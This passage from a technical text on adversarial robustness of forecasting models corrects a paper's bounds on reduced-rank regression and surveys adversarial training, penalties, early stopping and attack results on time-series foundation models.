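| 3 | any | identity | 1/κ(V) | κ(V) |
| 4 | any | any | 1/(κ(V)κ(G)) | κ(V)κ(G) |

*Here v_max is the largest singular value of V and v_r is the rth smallest.*

For example, suppose the squared errors for the three companies have weights 4, 4 and 1, so that V has diagonal entries 2, 2 and 1. According to Case 2, limiting the rank to 1 changes the norm by at most a factor of 2 in either direction, and limiting it to 2 does not change the norm.

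All four proofs assume that M_r is the truncated singular value decomposition of M, which keeps the r largest singular values and sets the rest to zero. Truncation keeps the largest singular value, so M and M_r have the same spectral norm, which is the claim in Case 1. Multiplying by V scales each norm by a factor between V's smallest and largest singular values, so the two norms differ by at most a factor of κ(V). Multiplying by G⁻¹ as well increases this bound by a factor of κ(G).

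Case 2 has a separate flaw, even if we accept the assumption about M_r. Let M have rows (6, 0, 4), (0, 6, 0) and (−8, 0, 3), and let V have diagonal entries 1, 1 and 0.1. The columns of M are perpendicular, so its singular values are their lengths, 10, 6 and 5, and truncating M to rank 2 deletes the third column. The weighted norm falls from 7.23 to 6.05, a ratio of 1.19, but the theorem's bound is 1. The proof does not cover matrices whose largest singular value belongs mainly to an output with a small weight. Here, the column of length 10 mostly affects the third output, whose weight is only 0.1. The bound in Case 3, which is 10 here, still holds.

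### What the fit cuts down

Choi and Alfeld credit the assumption about M_r to "Theorem 2.2 of Bernstein", but the reference number they give is for a reduced-rank regression textbook by Reinsel, Velu and Chen. Izenman's theorem on the same problem gives a different matrix, and a short derivation shows why.

Let LLᵀ be the covariance matrix of the inputs in the training data, measured from their means, with L invertible. For any candidate model N, the mean weighted squared error is

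E‖V(y − Nx)‖₂² = E‖V(y − Mx)‖₂² + E‖V(M − N)x‖₂².

There is no cross term because the residuals of a least-squares fit are uncorrelated with the inputs. The first term on the right does not depend on N, and the second equals ‖VML − VNL‖_F². The best model of rank r therefore makes VNL as close as possible to VML in the Frobenius norm. By the Eckart–Young theorem, which Izenman also uses, the closest matrix of rank r is the truncated singular value decomposition of VML. If P is the orthogonal projection onto the r leading left singular vectors of VML, then VM_rL = PVML, and multiplying by L⁻¹ gives

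VM_r = PVM.

The fit therefore keeps the directions in which the weighted forecasts vary most over the training data. These directions depend on each input's weights and on how much that input varies. SAS, a statistical software company, likewise describes its procedure in terms of the eigenvectors of the covariance matrix of the predicted responses.

Truncating M gives the same answer as the fit if the inputs are uncorrelated with equal variances and the fit weights all errors equally. Otherwise, the two results can differ greatly. Suppose two uncorrelated inputs have variances 100 and 1, and M has diagonal entries 1 and 2. The first forecast then has variance 100 and the second has variance 4. A rank-one model can keep only one forecast, and dropping the second adds only 4 to the mean squared error. The fit therefore has diagonal entries 1 and 0, and the spectral norm falls from 2 to 1.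 Truncating M would instead keep the second forecast and add 100 to the error.

V and G are both the identity in this example, so it contradicts all four theorems, each of which gives a ratio of exactly 1. Wu and Pillow warn against the same mistake, which they call a natural guess. In their example, one input has twice the effect on the outputs, but the other has nine times the variance. The rank-one fit keeps the input with the smaller effect, which again halves the norm.

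The assumption also conflicts with Choi and Alfeld's own definition of the fit M_r as the matrix that minimizes the loss with weights W. If the inputs are uncorrelated with equal variances, this fit truncates VM, not M, and so preserves the norm of VM. With a plain energy budget, the ratio is then exactly 1 for every W, and the ranges in Cases 2 and 3 are wider than necessary.

### The corrected bound

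An orthogonal projection never lengthens a vector. If the forecaster fits and judges the model with the same loss weights, then

‖VM_rG⁻¹‖₂ = ‖PVMG⁻¹‖₂ ≤ ‖VMG⁻¹‖₂.

The rank limit therefore never raises the worst case, whatever the weights, budget and inputs. Choi's hypothesis that tied outputs reduce robustness is false for reduced-rank regression under this condition, at least when the norm measures robustness.

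To find how much the limit can help, let σ₁ be the largest singular value of VML, which the fit preserves. Since VMG⁻¹ = VML(GL)⁻¹, the full model's norm is at most σ₁ divided by the smallest singular value of GL. The restricted model's norm is at least σ₁ divided by the largest singular value of GL. The ratio of norms therefore satisfies

1 ≤ ‖VMG⁻¹‖₂ / ‖VM_rG⁻¹‖₂ ≤ κ(GL).

With a plain energy budget and uncorrelated inputs, κ(GL) is the largest input standard deviation divided by the smallest. In the example with variances 100 and 1, it is 10, while the actual ratio is 2. No smaller bound would work in general. If M has diagonal entries 1 and 9.9, the two forecasts have standard deviations of 10 and 9.9, so the fit drops the second and the norm falls from 9.9 to 1.

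The ratio is exactly 1 if κ(GL) = 1, that is, if C is a multiple of the inverse of the inputs' covariance matrix. A misreport then uses more of the budget the more unusual it would be as a natural variation in the inputs. Such a budget might describe an attacker who has to avoid a monitor that looks for outliers. In the example, shifting the first input by 10 would use as much of the budget as shifting the second by 1. The worst attack then targets the first input, which moves the forecast that the fit keeps, so the limit doesn't reduce the damage.

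A large κ(GL) does not guarantee a large improvement. For example, suppose a series follows the stationary rule with lag coefficients (1.8, −0.81), and a forecaster uses two past values to predict the next two days directly. Consecutive values have a correlation of about 0.994, which makes κ(L) equal to 19. Yet with equal loss weights and a plain energy budget, limiting the rank to one lowers the norm only from 3.45 to 3.39. The worst attack moves both forecasts up or down together, and the rank-one fit keeps almost the same direction because the two forecasts also rise and fall together in ordinary data.

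A forecaster can check for this without refitting. Let u₁ be the leading left singular vector of VMG⁻¹, the direction in which the worst attack moves the weighted forecasts. The same attack on the restricted model moves them ‖Pu₁‖₂ times as much, so the restricted model's norm is at least ‖Pu₁‖₂ times the original norm. For the two-day forecaster above, ‖Pu₁‖₂ is about 0.98. In the example with variances 100 and 1, it is zero because the fit drops the output that the worst attack moves.

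The rank limit lowers accuracy on the training data, and the smaller norm may not make up for the loss. Suppose the full model in that example is perfectly accurate without an attack. Its worst squared error is then 4c². The rank-one model has a mean squared error of 4 without an attack, and the attacker can add only c², because the attack changes the first forecast and the existing error is in the second. The rank-one model therefore has the smaller worst-case error only if c is above about 1.15. When the data are noisy, the rank limit may also improve accuracy on new data, as it did in the neural recordings.

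### When the fit uses other weights

Forecasters often fit a model with one set of weights and judge it by another. Izenman shows that weighting by the inverse covariance matrix of the outputs turns reduced-rank regression into canonical correlation analysis, a standard way to find related combinations of two sets of variables. Wu and Pillow recommend weighting by the inverse covariance matrix of the noise when some outputs are noisier than others. These weights can be statistically sound without reflecting how much the forecaster loses from each error.

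With such a mismatch, a rank limit can help the attacker. Suppose two inputs are uncorrelated with variance 1, M has diagonal entries 1 and 0.99, and V and G both have rows (1.25, 0.75) and (0.75, 1.25). These loss weights penalize errors in the same direction much more than errors in opposite directions, as with the two food-service companies. The budget makes it much harder to shift both inputs in the same direction than in opposite directions.

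The attacker can do little against the full model. For c = 1, the attack (1.46, −1.29) is within the budget and moves the forecasts by 1.46 and −1.27, but these errors largely offset each other, so the weighted loss is only about 1. No other attack within the budget causes a noticeably larger loss, since the norm is about 1.006.

Suppose the forecaster fits a rank-one model with equal weights. The second forecast varies slightly less than the first, so the fit drops it and M₁ has diagonal entries 1 and 0. The same attack moves the first forecast by 1.46, but now nothing offsets that movement. The norm rises to 2.125 and the worst-case loss to about 4.5. Fitting the rank-one model with the weights in V would instead have lowered the norm slightly, to 0.995.

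To bound this effect, let V_f be the factor of the weights used in the fit. The derivation above gives V_fM_r = PV_fM, where P now comes from V_fML. With T = VV_f⁻¹, we get

VM_rG⁻¹ = (TPT⁻¹) · VMG⁻¹.

The matrix TPT⁻¹ splits a vector into two parts and deletes one of them. If the parts are not perpendicular, they may nearly cancel, and the remaining part can be longer than the original vector. The parts would be perpendicular without T. If T has condition number κ, it can reduce the angle between them only so far, to one whose sine is 2κ/(κ² + 1). The norm can therefore grow by at most a factor of

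½(κ + 1/κ).

In the example κ is 4, so the limit is 2.125, and the norm grows by a factor of 2.11.

The same argument works for the inputs, since the fit also satisfies M_r = MLP′L⁻¹, where P′ is the projection onto the leading right singular vectors of V_fML. This gives the same formula with κ(GL) in place of κ(T), and the smaller of the two values bounds the harm. A rank limit can therefore raise the worst case only if the fit and the loss use different weights and the budget does not match the input covariance (ignoring overall scale in both comparisons).

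This can happen in practice, as in some data that Izenman analysed. The task was to predict the head length and breadth of the second son in each of 25 families from those of the first son. Izenman found that six records in the usual published version of the data were wrong, and repeated the analysis with the originals. The covariances he gives imply unrestricted weights of about (0.57, 0.20) for length and (0.19, 0.56) for breadth. His rank-one fit, which uses the weighting for canonical correlation analysis, has rows (0.25, 0.62) and (0.21, 0.53).

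If we judge both models by the plain sum of squared changes under a plain energy budget, the rank limit raises the norm from 0.76 to 0.88 and the worst-case loss by about a third. A rank-one fit with equal weights would have left the norm almost unchanged, at just under 0.76. It would also have been slightly more accurate on the same 25 families, with a mean squared error of 64.8 instead of 66.6.

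### Which conclusions survive

Choi and Alfeld conclude that with equal loss weights and a plain energy budget, a forecaster can choose the rank for accuracy alone without risking a less robust model. This advice is sound, and the corrected bound extends it to all loss weights and budget matrices, provided that the model is fitted with the same weights the forecaster will use to judge it. The rank limit may improve robustness, so their stronger claim that it has no effect is wrong in general.

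The paper's Theorems 1, 3 and 4 are correct for uncorrelated inputs of equal variance and a fit with equal weights. For any inputs and any fit weights, the argument behind Theorem 4 shows that the ratio of norms is at most κ(VV_f⁻¹)κ(GL). This bound reduces to κ(V)κ(G) under the conditions above and to κ(GL) when the fit and the loss use the same weights. The paper's lower bounds are much too pessimistic. If κ(V) and κ(G) are both 4, Theorem 4 allows a rank limit to multiply the norm by 16, but the true maximum is 2.125.

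The paper's emphasis on the loss weights also needs to change. Choi and Alfeld say that the range of V's singular values determines how much a rank limit can matter, and that a forecaster can compute the bound in Case 2 from W alone. When the fit and the loss agree, V drops out of the bound, and the forecaster instead needs the budget matrix and the covariance of the inputs, which is easy to estimate from the training data. Choi and Alfeld are still right that the case of equal weights and a plain budget can hide important effects, since a mismatch of weights does no harm when the inputs are uncorrelated with equal variances and the budget is plain.

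Choi and Alfeld also say their theorems support earlier experiments in which reduced-rank models were often less robust than unrestricted ones. They attribute those results to outliers that distort the low-rank structure during training. Such outliers change M, so bounds on attacks against a trained model neither explain nor contradict these experiments.

There appears to be no published correction. The later *SHERLOC*, by Choi and colleagues, uses the same matrices M, W and C but does not cite the 2025 paper or discuss rank limits.

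## Training against the worst case

Limiting the rank changes the worst case only as a side effect, because the fit still aims at accuracy. A forecaster who expects an attack can instead use adversarial training, which chooses the weights that do best on falsified inputs. For a linear rule with one output, this amounts to ordinary regression with a penalty on the dual norm of the weights. With several outputs or a nonlinear model, a norm penalty is only an approximation.

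### One output

Suppose there are n training examples, and the rule w misses outcome yᵢ by rᵢ = w·xᵢ − yᵢ. As shown earlier, an attacker with budget c can raise the error to |rᵢ| + c‖w‖\*. Adversarial training therefore minimizes the mean over the examples of

(|rᵢ| + c‖w‖\*)².

The formula no longer contains the attacker's maximization, and the remaining problem is convex. Both |rᵢ| and ‖w‖\* are convex in w, and squaring a nonnegative convex function keeps it convex. Ribeiro and Schön solve the problem with standard convex optimization software. Maurya and colleagues instead train in rounds. In each round, they compute the worst attack on every example from its closed form, add it to the input, and take an ordinary gradient step on the altered examples.

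Let R be the mean squared residual and r̄ the mean absolute residual. Multiplying out the square gives

R + 2c r̄‖w‖\* + c²‖w‖\*².

Ridge regression and the lasso are older methods with similar objectives. Ridge minimizes R + λ‖w‖₂² and the lasso minimizes R + λ‖w‖₁, with λ chosen by the forecaster. With a separate limit on each input, the dual norm is the 1-norm, so adversarial training tends to set many weights to zero, as the lasso does. With an energy budget, the last term is ridge's penalty, but the middle term has a kink at w = 0 that ridge lacks.

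Because of this kink, the best rule ignores the inputs altogether once the budget is large enough. Moving away from w = 0 in a direction v changes the objective at the rate

(2/n)(c‖v‖\* Σ|yᵢ| − v·Σyᵢxᵢ).

This is nonnegative for every v exactly when c is at least ‖Σyᵢxᵢ‖ / Σ|yᵢ|, where the norm in the numerator is the one that defines the budget. Ridge regression shrinks the weights but never makes them all zero unless they were already zero without the penalty.

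The budget c is also easier to interpret than λ, because it is in the units of the inputs. A forecaster who converts the outcomes from dollars to cents can keep c unchanged but must raise the lasso's λ a hundredfold to get the same rule.

### A one-variable example

Suppose that the inputs 1 and 2 came with the outcomes 1 and 4, and the rule is wx. Least squares gives w = 1.8. For w between 1 and 2, the first forecast is too high by w − 1 and the second is too low by 4 − 2w. An attacker with c = 1 adds w to each error, so the objective is

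½[(2w − 1)² + (4 − w)²],

which has its minimum at w = 1.2. The same calculation for other budgets gives:

| Budget c | Weight from adversarial training | Squared error without attack | Worst-case squared error | Worst case for least squares | Ridge weight with λ = c² |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.80 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 1.80 |
| 0.5 | 1.67 | 0.44 | 2.25 | 2.29 | 1.64 |
| 1 | 1.20 | 1.30 | 4.90 | 5.80 | 1.29 |
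| 1.5 | 1.00 | 2.00 | 7.25 | 10.93 | 0.95 |
| 1.8 | 0 | 8.50 | 8.50 | 14.79 | 0.78 |

*Errors are means over the two examples.*

The weight reaches zero at c = 9/5, as the formula above predicts. It also stays at exactly 1 for every budget between about 1.19 and 1.69, because |r₁| has a kink at w = 1, where the rule fits the first example perfectly.

Ridge regression with λ = c² comes within 3% of the best worst-case error in every row. In general, the earlier bounds guarantee only that minimizing R + c²‖w‖\*² gives at most twice the smallest possible worst-case error. A forecaster with ridge software can therefore get most of the benefit against an energy budget by setting λ to c².

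### The price of accuracy

Dohmatob and Scetbon study how much ordinary accuracy a forecaster must give up for robustness when data is unlimited. They assume that the inputs are normally distributed with covariance matrix Σ and that the outcomes follow a true linear rule w₀ plus independent normal noise. Without an attack, w₀ is the best rule. They measure a rule's inaccuracy by ε, where ε² is its extra mean squared error compared with w₀, divided by the variance of w₀'s predictions. The true rule has ε = 0, and the rule that always predicts zero has ε = 1.

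Their candidate for a robust rule, w_λ, minimizes

(w − w₀)ᵀΣ(w − w₀) + λ‖w‖\*².

With λ = c², its worst-case error is within a constant factor of the best possible, for any norm budget. Under their assumptions the factor is at most 1 + √(2/π) ≈ 1.80, which follows from their formula for the worst-case error. For a budget matrix C, the rule is

w_λ = (Σ + λC⁻¹)⁻¹Σw₀,

which is ridge regression when C is the identity. They credit Xing and colleagues (2021) with showing that the exact optimum under an energy budget is also a ridge rule, but one whose λ solves a more complicated equation.

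Let ε_c be the inaccuracy of w_λ at λ = c². Allowing more inaccuracy than ε_c improves robustness by at most a constant factor. Dohmatob and Scetbon call ε_c the "free lunch" threshold. A forecaster who needs a smaller inaccuracy ε can lower λ until w_λ is just accurate enough, and the result is within a constant factor of the most robust rule with that accuracy.

For example, take one input with variance 1, a true weight of 1, noise with standard deviation 0.5 and a budget of 0.5. With λ = 0.25, the weight is 0.8, so ε_c = 0.2. The ordinary error rises from 0.25 to 0.29 and the worst-case error falls from 0.90 to 0.79. The weight that minimizes the worst-case error is about 0.73. Compared with a weight of 0.8, it lowers the worst-case error by less than 1% and raises the ordinary error to 0.32.

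Without noise, the true rule can be exactly optimal. In a second paper from 2023, on gradient descent, Dohmatob and Scetbon prove this for energy budgets up to

√(2/π) · ‖w₀‖₂ / √(w₀ᵀΣ⁻¹w₀).

In the one-input example, an attacker who can shift the input by up to about 80% of its standard deviation gives the forecaster no reason to change the rule. This result fails with any noise, because the ordinary error is then flat around w₀, so shrinking the weights slightly barely raises it but lowers the norm at a steady rate.

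The conflict is much sharper when many small weights add up. Suppose a rule has 10,000 independent inputs, each with a standard deviation of 0.01. It gives 1,000 of them a weight of 1 and the rest a weight of 0, so its predictions have a standard deviation of 0.32. An attacker who can shift each input by 0.001, a tenth of its standard deviation, can shift the prediction by 1. Any rule with inaccuracy ε has a 1-norm of at least 1,000(1 − ε), because moving the weights a distance d lowers the sum of any 1,000 of them by at most √1,000 d. If ε = 0.5, the attacker can still shift the prediction by at least 0.5. Always predicting zero gives a mean squared error of only 0.1, apart from noise, and no attack can increase it.

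### Early stopping

Forecasters often fit a rule by gradient descent from zero weights and stop before the weights converge. If an input has variance s² and is uncorrelated with the others, its weight reaches a fraction 1 − e^{−ts²} of its true value after time t. Ridge regression with penalty λ shrinks the weight to a fraction s²/(s² + λ) of that value. Both fractions are close to 1 for inputs that vary a lot and close to 0 for inputs that vary little, so stopping at time t is much like using ridge regression with λ proportional to 1/t.

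Dohmatob and Scetbon measure how well early stopping protects against attacks with an energy budget, assuming unlimited data and no noise. Stopping training at the best time gives a worst-case error at most 1.6862 times the smallest possible. If the inputs are uncorrelated and have equal variances, the error is the smallest possible.

This guarantee fails when some inputs are much easier to falsify than others. The same paper gives a family of examples with two uncorrelated inputs, each with variance 1. One member has true weights 0.1 and 1 and the budget 0.01α₁² + 100α₂² ≤ c². With c = 1, the attacker can shift the first input by 10 but the second by only 0.1. Dropping the first input brings the worst-case mean squared error down to about 0.036. Gradient descent raises both weights in proportion, so it never drops the first input alone. Its lowest worst-case error at any time is about 0.91,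 25 times as large, and the ratio grows without bound for more extreme members of the family.

Dohmatob and Scetbon restore the guarantee by first measuring the inputs in units of the budget, using the same change of variables as for the worst-case attack. Gradient descent then runs on 0.1x₁ and 10x₂. The second input now varies far more than the first, so its weight nearly reaches its final value before the first weight starts to grow.

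### More weights than training examples

With more input features than examples, many linear predictors typically fit the training data perfectly. When the attack budget is small, adversarial training selects the one with the smallest dual norm.

To see this, let the rows of X be the training inputs, and let N be the smallest dual norm of any w with Xw = y. By convex duality, there is a vector a with a·y = N for which Xᵀa has size at most 1 in the budget's norm. Any rule w with residuals r then satisfies

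‖w‖\* ≥ a·Xw = a·(y + r) ≥ N − n‖a‖∞ r̄.

The training objective is at least (r̄ + c‖w‖\*)², since a mean of squares is at least the square of the mean. If c ≤ 1/(n‖a‖∞), this bound is at least c²N², which is the objective's value at the smallest-norm rule that fits the data perfectly.

Adversarial training can stop fitting the data perfectly quite abruptly. If the n training inputs are perpendicular to each other and all have length ℓ, and the outcomes all have the same size, the threshold under an energy budget is ℓ/√n, and all the weights become zero at that same budget. With 100 inputs of length 10, adversarial training fits the data perfectly for c below 1 and sets all the weights to zero for c above 1, whereas ridge regression shrinks the weights gradually.

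Ribeiro and Schön give a formula for the norm of the perfectly fitting rule with the smallest 2-norm. Suppose the m inputs are uncorrelated with variance 1, the true weights have length ρ, and the noise has variance σ². If m and n are large and γ = m/n is above 1, the squared length of the fitted weights is about

ρ²/γ + σ²/(γ − 1).

With ρ = σ = 1, this is 1.5 for twice as many inputs as examples and 0.21 for ten times as many. Extra inputs therefore protect against attacks with an energy budget. This protection is less valuable than it looks, because the rule becomes robust as it comes to resemble one that ignores the data. Its mean squared error without an attack goes from 2.5 to 2.01, close to the error of 2 from always predicting zero.

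A per-input budget gives a different result, because the 1-norm of the weights hardly falls as inputs are added. Ribeiro and Schön's explanation relies on a conjecture about the 1-norm of random projections, which their simulations support. When m is much larger than n, the conjecture follows because the projected weights point in an almost random direction. A random vector in m dimensions has a 1-norm of about √(2m/π) times its 2-norm, and the growth of this factor with m offsets the shrinking 2-norm.

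More data can also make a perfectly fitting rule less robust. If the forecaster rescales the inputs to keep their typical length fixed, and m is much larger than n, the squared length of the weights is roughly proportional to n, so doubling the training set roughly doubles c²‖w‖₂².

Ribeiro and Schön also compared training methods on simulated data with 100 examples and input vectors of fixed typical length. Under ridge regression, which penalizes the 2-norm, the 1-norm of the weights kept growing with the number of inputs, however large the penalty. Adversarial training with an energy budget behaved similarly for small c and set all the weights to zero for large c. Only the lasso and adversarial training with a per-input budget kept the error under per-input attacks from growing indefinitely.

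### Several outputs

With several outputs, the residual rᵢ is a vector, and adversarial training with an energy budget minimizes the mean over the examples of

max ‖rᵢ + Mα‖₂², over all α with ‖α‖₂ ≤ c.

This is still a convex function of M, because it is a maximum of convex functions. But it no longer has a closed form, and evaluating it requires solving a trust-region problem for every example. A simpler approach is to penalize the spectral norm and minimize the mean of

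(‖rᵢ‖₂ + c‖M‖₂)².

By the earlier bounds for several outputs, the penalized objective is at least as large as the exact one and at most twice as large. For example, if the attack can move only the first output, by up to 1, and the existing error is 1, all in the second output, the exact worst squared error is 2 and the penalized version gives 4. For other budgets and losses, the penalty is the corresponding induced norm, which may be hard to compute.

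A spectral penalty changes a rule less than ridge regression does. Suppose the true rule is the two-day forecast matrix M, and its inputs are uncorrelated with variance 1 (real consecutive prices are highly correlated). Minimizing ‖N − M‖_F² + c²‖N‖₂² over all matrices N caps the singular values and leaves those below the cap unchanged. With c = 1, it lowers the first singular value from 2.63 to 1.32 and keeps the second at 0.38. Ridge regression with λ = 1 halves every weight, and therefore both singular values. The two new rules have the same worst-case loss, but the ridge rule is less accurate. If both prices rise by 1, Friday's forecast rises by 0.5 under the original rule, 0.45 after the spectral penalty, and 0.25 after ridge.

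These calculations assume that the forecaster can choose every entry of M freely. If the later forecasts come from applying a one-day rule repeatedly, the objective may not be convex in the rule's coefficients. For example, a single-lag rule with coefficient θ has a two-day weight of θ². If the best two-day weight is 1, then θ = 1 and θ = −1 are equally good two days ahead, while θ = 0, halfway between them, is worse.

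An exact equivalence between robust and penalized regression holds for an attacker who corrupts the training inputs as a single table. Suppose this attacker can add to X any matrix Δ with spectral norm at most c. For one output,

max ‖(X + Δ)w − y‖₂ = ‖Xw − y‖₂ + c‖w‖₂.

The left side cannot be larger, by the triangle inequality. The corruption Δ = c·rwᵀ/(‖r‖₂‖w‖₂) reaches the bound because Δw then has length c‖w‖₂ and points along the residual vector r. This corruption shifts each example in proportion to its residual, whereas adversarial training allows the full budget on every example. Roth and colleagues credit El Ghaoui and Lebret (1997) and Bertsimas and Copenhaver (2018) with equivalences between robust and penalized linear regression.

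With several outputs, corrupting X is usually not enough for equality, because the change ΔMᵀ in the forecasts may be unable to align with the matrix of residuals. Equality holds again if the corruption can be any linear function D of the weights with ‖D(M)‖_F ≤ c‖M‖_F, and the largest error is then the Frobenius norm of the residuals plus c‖M‖_F. But such a corruption can make the error in one output depend on the weights of another, which corrupting X alone cannot do.

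### Nonlinear forecasters

A nonlinear forecaster f is approximately linear near a given input x, with its Jacobian J(x), the matrix of its partial derivatives, in place of M. The largest change in the forecast within a small budget c is therefore about c‖J(x)‖, using the induced norm for the chosen budget and loss.

This estimate can be wrong for larger shifts. For f(x) = x² at x = 0, the Jacobian is zero, so the estimated effect of any attack is zero, but a shift of 1 changes the output by 1. The error is limited if the Jacobian changes slowly. If moving the input by a distance t changes J by at most Kt in spectral norm, the estimate for shifts of size up to c is off by at most Kc²/2. For x², K is 2, so the bound is c², which equals the error at x = 0.

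A guarantee for every input requires a Lipschitz constant L, a number such that moving the input by any distance t changes the output by at most Lt. For a model with one output, Ribeiro and Schön show that the worst-case mean squared error is at most the mean of (|r| + cL)². Unlike the linear formula, this is only an upper bound, because the model may be steepest far from the inputs it receives.

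The Lipschitz constant of a neural network is also hard to compute. A common substitute is the product of the spectral norms of its layers, which is a valid upper bound if the steps between the layers never increase distances. This bound can be very loose. If one layer multiplies two inputs by 10 and 0.1, and the next multiplies them by 0.1 and 10, the product of the norms is 100, but the two layers together leave the inputs unchanged.

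In 2019, Roth and colleagues linked adversarial training to a penalty on the norm of the network's Jacobian at the training inputs. Suppose the budget is too small for an attack to leave the region in which the network is linear, and projected gradient ascent searches for the attack that maximizes the q-norm of the change in the outputs. In the limit where the ascent becomes a version of the power method, training on the attacks it finds is equivalent to penalizing the p→q norm of the Jacobian, computed in the same way. They prove this for all nine combinations of the 1-, 2- and ∞-norms. For the three that are NP-hard to compute, the equivalence still holds, but both procedures may miss the worst attack and so underestimate the norm.

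In their experiments on image classifiers, networks trained with a spectral-norm penalty on the Jacobian were as robust as adversarially trained ones, and both were much more robust than networks trained normally. A penalty on the spectral norms of the separate layers made little difference. Both successful methods also made the networks more nearly linear around the data, so the Jacobian stayed accurate for attacks up to about the size used in training.

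### Evidence from neural forecasters

Anand and Pappas tested adversarial training on the full nonlinear forecaster whose linear version appeared earlier. They trained it to predict 12 hours of one customer's hourly electricity use from the previous 84. They then generated attacks on it and trained it further on the attacked inputs, with the true outcomes as targets. They did this in three versions, each with a different limit on the attacks. Two limits were the alarm thresholds of different detectors, and the third was a direct cap on the change in the input.

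| Limit on attacks | Mean absolute error without attack | Error under attack | Length of attack | Error under attack ÷ length | Increase in error ÷ length |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neural-network detector | 46.36 | 224.86 | 634.49 | 0.35 | 0.28 |
| Forecast-error detector | 46.20 | 107.87 | 236.09 | 0.46 | 0.26 |
| Cap on input change | 46.35 | 153.91 | 397.04 | 0.39 | 0.27 |

*The last column is calculated from the others.*

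Anand and Pappas divide each model's error under attack by the length of the attack, and conclude that the neural-network detector gave a model about 10% more robust than the cap on inputs did. But this ratio includes the error that the model makes without an attack, which adds less to the ratio when the attack is longer. If we subtract that error first, the three models are almost equally robust and their order reverses. Anand and Pappas also do not report the original model's error under attack on these data, so we cannot tell from the table how much adversarial training helped.

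They do make this comparison on three other data sets, with the neural-network detector. Further training lowered the error under attack by 5% for road traffic, 16% for river flow and 3% for US births. For river flow, the gain came entirely from the error without an attack, which fell from 10.62 to 7.35. The error that the attack added rose from 1.44 to 2.75. For traffic, the added error fell by about 8% and the error without an attack rose by about 6%, which is closer to the trade-off in the linear theory.

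*Are Time-Series Foundation Models Deployment-Ready?* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested six foundation models, which are trained once on many kinds of series and then applied to new ones without refitting. The tests covered eight data sets from areas such as energy, weather and sales, with an input window of 128 values. The attacks changed between a quarter and all of these values. Some used the model's gradients, and others only queried the model and observed its forecasts. The table gives the increase in error as a multiple of the error without an attack, so a value of 1 means the error doubled.

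| Model | Gradient attack | Query attack |
|---|---|---|
| TimesFM | 14.59 to 48.79 | 0.96 to 3.99 |
| TimeMoE | 0.04 to 0.81 | 0.37 to 1.60 |
| UniTS | 0.06 to 1.46 | −0.01 to 0.23 |
| Moirai | 0.31 to 1.63 | 0.06 to 0.72 |
| Chronos | not reported | 0.05 to 1.11 |
| TabPFN-TS | not reported | 0.52 to 2.50 |

*Lowest and highest results over the eight data sets, each averaged over several budgets.*

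Unlike a norm for a linear rule, these figures are only lower bounds on the worst case, because a better attack might do more damage. For example, TimeMoE looks robust to gradient attacks, but the query attack did more damage to it on all eight data sets, despite using less information about the model. Its low figures in the first column are therefore due more to a weak attack than to a robust model. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the part of TimeMoE that routes inputs to different subnetworks disrupts the gradients.

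The budgets were also not always small. The largest allowed the input to change by one variance at every time step. Variance is in squared units, so for a series with a standard deviation of 10, this would permit changes of 100, or ten standard deviations, unless the data were standardized first. Such budgets may partly explain the size of the increases for TimesFM. As Zhang and colleagues note, dividing by the ordinary error also exaggerates the effect on models that were already very accurate.

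Some of their findings agree with the linear theory. The most recent values had the most influence on the forecast, as in the futures markets, where the last day was always the best one to check. Longer windows improved ordinary accuracy but gave the attacker more inputs to change. When Zhang and colleagues extended the window from 128 to 512 values and used gradients to attack half of them, the error rose more than sevenfold. For a linear rule with a per-input budget, quadrupling the number of inputs multiplies the largest shift by four if the added weights are as large as the old ones, and by less if they are smaller.
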